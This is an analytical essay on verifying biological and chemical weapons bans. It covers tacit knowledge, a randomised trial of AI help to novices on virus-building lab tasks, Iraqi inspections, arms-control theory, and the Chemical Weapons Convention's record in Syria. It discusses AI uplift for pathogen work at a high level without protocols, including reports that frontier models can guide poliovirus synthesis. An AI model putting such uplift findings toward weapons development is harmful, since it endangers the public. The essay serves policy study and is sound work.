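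Most of this spread is hard to reverse. Readers still know what an article said after a journal retracts it, and customers keep the equipment they have bought even if the seller later loses its licence. Nobody can recall a released AI model either, so Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, think developers should sometimes withhold dangerous systems, though they admit that such restrictions nearly always hinder some beneficial uses. A regime can make it harder to act, and arrests can remove particular people, but the number of actors who must be stopped rarely falls by much. Practical skill is the main exception, because it disappears when the people who have it retire without training anyone else.

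### Why instructions are often not enough

Far more people can obtain instructions than can carry them out, which is the strongest argument against reading too much into a growing number of actors. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes this argument about nuclear weapons, using the historical record and designers' recollections. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's account in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

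MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design stopped and the designers never passed on their skills, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, become uninvented. A later team would know that a bomb is possible, which the original team did not, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) builds on this idea and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament last.

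*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley 2012) makes a similar argument about biology. She expanded it into a 2014 book that draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Microbes are sensitive to their surroundings and handling, so they behave unpredictably, and a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another. She finds that biological weapons programmes have been slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

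The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and had the resources of a superpower, yet Ouagrham-Gormley's chapter on it is subtitled "failed integration". Secrecy was part of the difficulty in programmes like this one, because it kept departments from talking freely, so a team that had solved a problem could not easily teach the next team that met it. The Soviet Union still produced biological weapons, so the case suggests that the need for tacit knowledge slows a programme and raises its costs, but does not prove that it stops a determined state.

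Iraq had a government budget and foreign equipment, and by the 1991 Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. But the munitions were crude and would probably have dispersed the agents badly. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons* (Adalja, 2015) lists Iraq among the programmes on which Ouagrham-Gormley bases her argument, along with those of the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Adalja admitted that audiences at his many talks on biological weapons kept asking why nobody had carried out a large attack if the process was so easy, and that his answers had never satisfied him.

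Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious cult with several members trained in science. In the early 1990s it tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it sprayed what it had made in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died from these attempts. The anthrax came from a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals. The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that Aum and the South African programme ran into the same obstacles as much larger programmes, and that secrecy made those obstacles worse.

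Aum's record is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than people sometimes suggest. The group chose a harmless strain partly because it lacked ordinary information, and a better-informed adviser might have prevented the mistake. The cases are also few and old, and they date from a time when groups had to do themselves much of what they can now buy. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) offers somewhat newer evidence from interviews with the research group that synthesised poliovirus, which showed that repeating the experiment was hard and slow even for virologists who knew the system. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites work indicating that frontier AI models can now guide a user through that procedure accurately. Hear This Idea published an interview in which Ouagrham-Gormley was asked whether AI would make such weapons much easier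 to develop. According to George Mason University's summary (2024), she answered that new tools bring their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

### Testing whether AI replaces the missing skill

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such tests cannot show whether a novice with a model could do the laboratory work.

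Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

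The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, by 68.8 to 55.3 per cent, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

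Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a modest reduction in success, no effect, and more than a doubling, though the model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. Gains at separate steps could in principle compound. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent steps, the chance of finishing all three would nearly triple. For the three core tasks together, however, the same model estimated that AI made success only 1.32 times as likely, again with a wide interval.

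The participants' experience suggests why the help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices were unlikely to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group trusted the models less as the weeks went by.

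The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the main test. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real attacker would have more work to do than the participants, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI and a newer model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

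On digital tasks, the gains are larger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the human studies since 2023, lists 57 novices in that study. The two wet-lab studies it lists from 2025 had only eight and ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

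As of November 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested 2026 models with novices in a laboratory. The closest is a small exercise in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer. Novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, and the plans written with Beam scored lower. Nobody carried out the plans, and the comparison doesn't show how much either model adds to an internet search. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

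Even a clear result could be hard to translate into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future version of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique of the trial, argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will make experts dangerous first. Sandberg and Nelson's chain supports that criticism. A trained microbiologist can already complete most of the steps, so help with the remaining step could be enough, whereas a novice given the same help still fails at the others.

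## What inspectors can establish, and why states limit what they see

Inspectors who cannot judge a state by the size of its stocks have to judge its sites and activities. They need to know whether the state's declaration is correct, whether it is complete, and what the permitted activities it lists are for. They can usually be fairly confident about correctness, less confident about completeness, and least confident about purpose.

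If a government declares a vaccine plant with two fermenters, the steel tanks in which microbes grow, inspectors can find and measure them in an afternoon. Checking that the declaration is complete is harder, because visits to the plant can't rule out a third tank elsewhere in the country. Inspectors have to compare the declaration with import records, satellite pictures and the recollections of former staff. The purpose of the two declared tanks may be harder still to establish, because they can grow a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and the only difference may be a written order or a plan in someone's head.

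Some finds do make their purpose clear, such as a bomb filled with anthrax, even if inspectors don't know how many others exist. Good outside records can also make it easier to check whether a declaration is complete. Iraq declared that it had imported 819 long-range missiles. The only confirmed supplier gave UN inspectors its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines, and the inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of the missiles. In their report of these results, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), the inspectors cautioned that their accounts covered the totals Iraq had declared, and that they had not verified every total. They could not draw up a balance for biological weapons at all, because they had no firm basis for either side of it.

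### Why most alarms would be false

Illicit sites are rare, so even a good inspection method will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 10,000 sites have equipment that could grow dangerous microbes, and five of them do illicit work. An inspection raises an alarm at 90 per cent of the illicit sites and, wrongly, at 2 per cent of the legitimate ones.

true alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

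false alarms = 9,995 × 0.02 = 199.9

share of alarms that are true = 4.5 / 204.4 = 2.2 per cent

Inspectors would have about 204 alarms to follow up, about 200 of them at hospitals, breweries and universities that had done nothing wrong. They would also have a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one of the five illicit sites, assuming inspections succeed or fail independently.

A more sensitive test would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if it caught all five illicit sites, that share would be only 2.4 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the test wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of legitimate sites instead of 2 per cent, about 18 per cent of the alarms would be true.

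Inspectors can get a similar effect by retesting the sites flagged by the first test. A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 204 suspect sites to about four true alarms and four false ones. This works only if the two tests err for different reasons. If both react to the same innocent feature, such as an unusually secure laboratory, the second will flag the same sites again. The second test also misses some illicit sites, so overall detection falls from 90 to 81 per cent.

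Choosing carefully which sites to visit helps most. Inspectors could rule out sites whose equipment is unsuitable and use intelligence to pick out suspicious ones among the rest. If they could narrow the 10,000 sites to 100 that included four of the five illicit ones, they would expect 3.6 true alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be true. However, they would not visit the fifth illicit site.

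### How growth media exposed Iraq's programme

The best field test of biological inspection took place in Iraq between 1991 and 1998. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to disclose and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify the disclosures and supervise the weapons' destruction. Its inspectors had the authority to go anywhere at any time and examine anything they considered relevant. UNMOVIC, which later replaced UNSCOM, doubted that other inspection regimes would get such powers, and its *Observations and Lessons Learned* stresses that the Council imposed them as an enforcement measure after a war.

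Iraq ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in June 1991, as UNMOVIC records, and for the next four years denied ever having had an offensive programme. It admitted only to a defensive research project with ten staff. Its main production plant, Al Hakam, supposedly made protein for animal feed. The Middle East Policy Council describes a plant, apparently Al Hakam, with an ordinary fence, a few guard posts and almost no other visible security. Coalition forces had not attacked it during the Gulf War because it seemed innocuous.

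In autumn 1994 the commission reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraq and friendly governments. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the review tried to account for the equipment and microbial growth media that Iraq had acquired. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that inspectors found 22 tonnes of unused media and that another 20 tonnes were missing, though a press report at the time, Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), put the amount in question at 17 tonnes.

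Iraq said that its hospitals had used the missing media to diagnose patients. Inspectors rejected this explanation because the types and amounts of media did not fit hospital use and pointed to industrial-scale production. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, Iraq also supported its story with documents that proved to be forged. When the evidence emerged in March 1995, at least two Security Council members had begun to press for an end to trade sanctions. The evidence convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

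The commission compared the amount of growth media Iraq had imported with the peaceful use Iraq claimed for it. This showed that Iraq's explanation was false, but not how much biological agent Iraq had made. The method worked because Iraq had imported far more than its hospitals could have used, and because other governments shared what they knew. Growth media are still too common to track worldwide, as Tucker's comparison implied.

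A state that expects such a check can avoid imports. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to develop and produce its own growth media. The team found no direct evidence that anyone used these media to grow anthrax after 1991.

### What Iraq admitted, and what stayed open

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced large quantities of two agents, but denied putting them into weapons. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes what followed. Iraq repeated the denial on 4 August in what it called a full, final and complete disclosure. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left for Jordan. On 17 August, Iraqi officials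 withdrew the disclosure, blamed Kamel for hiding information, and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. They also said the Al Hakam plant had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

Iraq admitted to the programme five weeks before Kamel left, under pressure from the growth-media evidence and in the hope of getting sanctions lifted. His departure therefore explains only the later admission of the weapons. Even with almost unlimited access, inspectors had needed four years to get Iraq to admit to the programme.

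By then the commission was monitoring 79 biological sites, only five of which had a known major role in the weapons programme. The others included 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, which were monitored because they might have equipment that a weapons programme could use. Inspectors sorted the sites into four grades and put nine under the most intense monitoring. They made over 150 visits in about six months, mostly without notice, and used 22 cameras at three sites to watch for changes between visits. This kind of selection improves the ratio of true alarms to false ones, but it took a great deal of effort to monitor one country under sanctions.

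Many questions remained open when inspections ended in 1998. Iraq had secretly destroyed large numbers of weapons in 1991, breaking the rule that inspectors had to supervise destruction. It later said that 157 of the destroyed bombs had held biological agents. Inspectors could not account for about 500 bombs of the same type because of the state of the wreckage. Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time conflicted with the physical evidence at the site. According to the Acronym Institute, a panel of experts found Iraq's September 1997 disclosure incomplete, inadequate and technically flawed.

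In August 1998, Iraq demanded that the commission either prove that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. The commission refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information and the Security Council had required Iraq to disclose it. That was a fair reading of the rules, but it left Iraq having to prove that it had kept nothing after it had destroyed much of the evidence. The gaps in a state's accounts look very similar whether it secretly destroyed its weapons or secretly kept them.

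### Why a state with nothing left might still refuse

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no banned weapons left, though it planned to resume once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, which prolonged the sanctions and eventually led to the 2003 war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer an explanation that also covers many other failed negotiations, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but anything else it reveals may help an enemy attack that state.

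In the model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers terms or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in arms. Opening up makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the monitoring state's chances in a conflict.

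A deal must make cheating unattractive. With the notation slightly simplified, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus from the deal, the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward and then take away. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts future gains. The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain, minus the cost of the attempt.

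A weapon that someone can grow in days requires much closer monitoring than one that takes years to build. The example below uses invented values of 5 for S, 20 for G and 0.5 for k, and ignores discounting. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a round, monitoring must detect at least 22 per cent of unfinished attempts. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to 63 per cent.

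Some states can see enough from outside, with spies and satellites, to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on this a "closed deal". If outside watching is not enough, the inspected state has to open up, but inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. An "open deal" is therefore possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is no higher than the maximum that is safe for the inspected state. If openness carried no risk, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could accept near-perfect monitoring.

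A state's refusal to admit inspectors does not prove its guilt. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, an arming state stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, even though its rival already knows it is arming.

### Three tests of the theory

Coe and Vaynman apply the theory to Iraq between 1990 and 2003, when the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

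The second case is the period between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and journalists could see them under construction. They reached no such agreement on land and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections because they might have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

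The third case is the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but by 1972 satellites could be used to count missile silos well enough for the first strategic arms agreement. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to watch. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not itself accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty that banned these missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

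The theory makes "if and only if" claims, so two kinds of cases would contradict it. States might comply with an agreement even though neither intelligence nor acceptable inspections could catch cheats, or they might reject one even though adequate monitoring was safe for both sides. States seem to have signed the Biological Weapons Convention without adequate monitoring. However, the model counts an agreement as a deal only if nobody arms, and the Soviet Union did arm, so Coe and Vaynman could say the convention was never a deal in their sense. That defence is reasonable, but it means the theory explains compliance better than it explains why states sign treaties.

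The Iraqi case fits their account less well than they suggest. They write that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect its security, not because it had something to hide. But the United Nations recorded Iraq's later admission that it had limited its disclosures in 1991 to keep substantial prohibited weapons and capabilities. Its early obstruction was at least partly ordinary cheating, and their account fits the later years better. In their model, both states also know how dangerous openness is. American officials largely did not, and many took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. The trade-off may have prevented a deal in Iraq, but this misunderstanding made the trade-off much more dangerous.

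The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate would not change their main results, but that a higher one would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished. This could matter a great deal in biology, because if nearly all alarms are false, a government may doubt that compliance will protect it.

The trade-off can become less severe. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that Soviet leaders changed their minds in the 1980s about how much secrecy they needed. Better sensors can also reduce the need for visits, and a trusted third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect sites without passing on what it sees. But third-party inspection works only if the inspected state believes that the inspectors will keep its secrets, and American penetration of the teams in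 Iraq gave states reason to doubt that.

### Placing chemistry, biology and AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off worst, and compare them on two dimensions. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement. The two dimensions give four predictions, shown here with some of the paper's examples.

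| | Few, specialised uses | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, with intelligence or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities: nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects, the "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

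Vaynman and Volpe tested the predictions on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. In the 1960s, for example, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provisions for verification. By the late 1970s armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair one could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe note that the first round was already stalling over verification when the two sides signed a missile agreement in June 1979, which suggests that worsening relations between the superpowers were not the only cause.

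They treat chemical technology as hard to distinguish but militarily specialised, so they expect states to accept intrusive inspections within narrow limits. They think companies pressed for limits that would protect trade secrets because the chemical industry is everywhere in the civilian economy. They put biology in the same category until the molecular biology revolution began in 1953, and in the dead zone after that.

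This difference between the two fields is less secure than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the article, Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological weapons in the same way, saying that specialised military units handle them and that civilian counterparts are widespread. Neither dimension directly measures whether a technology can copy itself, which is the most obvious difference between nerve agents and microbes. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because its verification problems left it flawed. If both a treaty without verification and the absence of a treaty support the theory, only a well-verified agreement on a dead-zone technology would count against it.

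AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe forecast in their conclusion that it will fall in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings. They also expect states to refuse that access because the same algorithms will support many other weapons and products. The forecast is plausible for software but weaker for chips, which inspectors might be able to count without examining any algorithm.

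For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest that states regulate use instead of possession. They accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for an attack on a satellite, but it is a poor substitute for prevention when someone could release a contagious pathogen.

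## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into the chemical industry, where weapons are rare and companies have many trade secrets to protect. Its drafters limited the intrusion by matching scrutiny to the risk each chemical poses. A laboratory that makes half a kilogram of sarin to test gas masks faces closer checks than a factory that makes thousands of tonnes of an ordinary solvent.

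### Declarations and schedules

A new party has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds, any plant that has made them since 1946, and its plans for destroying both. After that it reports every year on civilian plants that make or use sensitive chemicals. A government office in each country collects the figures from companies and sends them to the OPCW.

The treaty's three schedules determine how much a plant has to report and when inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that armies have developed or used as weapons, along with their closest precursors, and few of these have any peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which caused many of the gas deaths in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants that make large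 amounts of other organic chemicals also have to report, because some of them could switch to making weapons.

| | Examples | A plant must report above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard, ricin | 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for defensive work | Any plant that must report |
| **Schedule 2** | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
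| **Schedule 3** | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| **Other organic chemicals** | Many solvents and intermediates | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for permitted purposes. Tucker estimates that this is far less than an army would need. The thresholds offer much less protection against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which needed only a small amount of sarin. Stopping such a group depends mainly on the police and on the national laws that the treaty requires each party to pass.

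### Visiting the chemical industry

Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for four days. For Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants, they give five days' notice and normally stay for one day. They tour the site, compare its records with its declaration, and look for signs that it has made Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also take samples. A plant can hide a good deal in five days, but residues can remain in pipes and seals, and several years of consistent accounts are hard to forge.

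The OPCW inspected 241 industrial facilities a year before the pandemic and spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections in 2022, according to Revill. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection. If inspectors picked 241 at random each year, a given site would have about a 61 per cent chance of going ten years without a visit. In practice they visit the more sensitive plants much more often, so the long gaps are mostly at plants making unscheduled chemicals. The number of inspections fell during the pandemic. Britain's statement to the November 2026 conference, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, welcomed a 2027 budget that would restore inspections to 241.

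Chemical companies could have blocked the inspection system, but many helped to design it. Governments held trial inspections at real plants while they were still negotiating the treaty, which Revill considers important to the system's development. The trials gave companies a chance to learn what inspectors would want to see and to press for protection of trade secrets. American manufacturers later campaigned for the Senate to approve the treaty. They also had a commercial motive, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that stay outside it.

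### Destroying the stockpiles

The treaty's biggest success is the destruction of every stockpile that a party had declared. Eight states declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine-tenths of it in Russia and the United States. Inspectors checked the contents of each store against the declaration. They then stayed at the destruction plants during operations, watched the munitions go in, and checked that the agent had been irreversibly destroyed. The treaty forbids dumping weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits, although these methods are cheaper.

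The original deadline for destroying the stockpiles was 2007. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed its last sarin rockets. *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* (Arias, 2024) points out that the work had taken 26 years. Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, describes eliminating Cold War stockpiles as the mission the treaty's founders mainly had in mind.

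Inspectors were well suited to overseeing the destruction of chemical weapons. The weapons sat in guarded depots in quantities that are hard to hide. Most of the agent had come from dedicated plants, which states could demolish or convert to civilian use under supervision. The owners were also fairly willing to disarm. The US Congress had ordered the army to destroy its older chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and cut their stocks. Much of the destruction might therefore have happened without the treaty, but each country would then have had to rely on the other's word or its own spies to know whether tens of thousands of tonnes of agent had been destroyed.

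The 72,300-tonne total includes only the stockpiles that states declared. It leaves out the munitions that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War, which Japan must destroy under separate rules. At the November 2026 conference, the Chinese delegation complained that Japan had missed four deadlines and might miss a fifth in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. More seriously, the total also leaves out whatever states chose to hide.

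### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspections are meant to find hidden weapons, and the accused state has no right to refuse one. The OPCW's governing body, the 41-member Executive Council, can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against the inspection within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the country. It can then dispute the boundary of the area to be inspected, but it must allow some access inside the requested boundary within 108 hours of the team's arrival. It may still cover equipment or remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

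A party can also ask for an investigation of alleged use, in which inspectors collect samples and interview patients and witnesses. The OPCW is supposed to begin within 24 hours of the request.

No state had requested either procedure by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). That still appeared true in November 2026, when parties worried about Sudan were asking its government for clarification, a much milder step. States have preferred to arrange missions case by case, usually with the consent of the country concerned. The OPCW lists such missions over the previous decade in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain.

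Part of the reluctance is that accusing another state is risky. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal how it learned of it, and it risks a hostile request in return. Even a well-founded accusation could turn up nothing, because four and a half days may be enough to move a few cylinders or drums. The accused state can then claim that the inspectors have cleared it.

In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites, including Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice under a special decision of the Executive Council and had found no scheduled chemicals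 or suspicious activity.

Greengarden offers possible explanations for that result. Syria had postponed the first visit, so it had more than five weeks' notice, and the inspectors did not see every area. The centre might also have stored chlorine, which is not on any of the Convention's schedules. These are good reasons to distrust the earlier visits, but chlorine would have been a problem for a challenge inspection too, because inspectors who found it at a site said to make medicines would still have had to show what it was for.

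Practical obstacles have also built up through disuse. At the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW had no usable visa information for 20 parties. Parties must settle these matters in advance, because a team that has to negotiate them after a request loses the advantage of surprise.

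### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia helped persuade President Bashar al-Assad to give up his chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, during the civil war, and specialists destroyed them abroad and at sea.

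The declaration was incomplete. In 2017 government forces used sarin again, at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government.

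The Syrian case therefore tested whether inspectors could find what a state had left out of its declaration, and for ten years they could not. They did notice gaps and contradictions, opened 26 questions about them, and refused to confirm the declaration. The OPCW also set up separate teams to investigate attacks in Syria. A fact-finding mission, created in 2014, established whether someone had used a chemical weapon, and a second team, which member states authorised in 2018, could identify who had used it. By January 2026 the second team had issued five reports on seven cases, according to Defence24. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member in this way (AP, 2026).

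The hidden weapons became known only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW learned of more than 100 others that might have been involved. Samples taken at one site in April 2025 contained signs of nerve agents, according to the UN's *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*. Russia disputed that finding and accused the OPCW of trying to blame the former government.

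In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Some bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and some rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). By then the new government had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to its UN ambassador (cited in Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

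Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production plant and two storage sites. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, in a decision with 67 co-sponsors (Sio, 2026, *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. This was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, according to *The situation in the Middle East* (UN, 2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. The bombs were empty, so destroying them removed a means of delivering chemical agents but none of the agents themselves.

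According to Defence24, 19 of the 26 questions about the programme are still open, and they may involve large amounts of agent. Some evidence is probably gone for good. Israel bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that the strikes had made the search harder and that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration. Inspectors in Iraq had the same difficulty after the government there secretly destroyed its own weapons.

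### Poisons outside the schedules

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that July after coming into contact with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russian agents, and Russia denied involvement. Five months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile.

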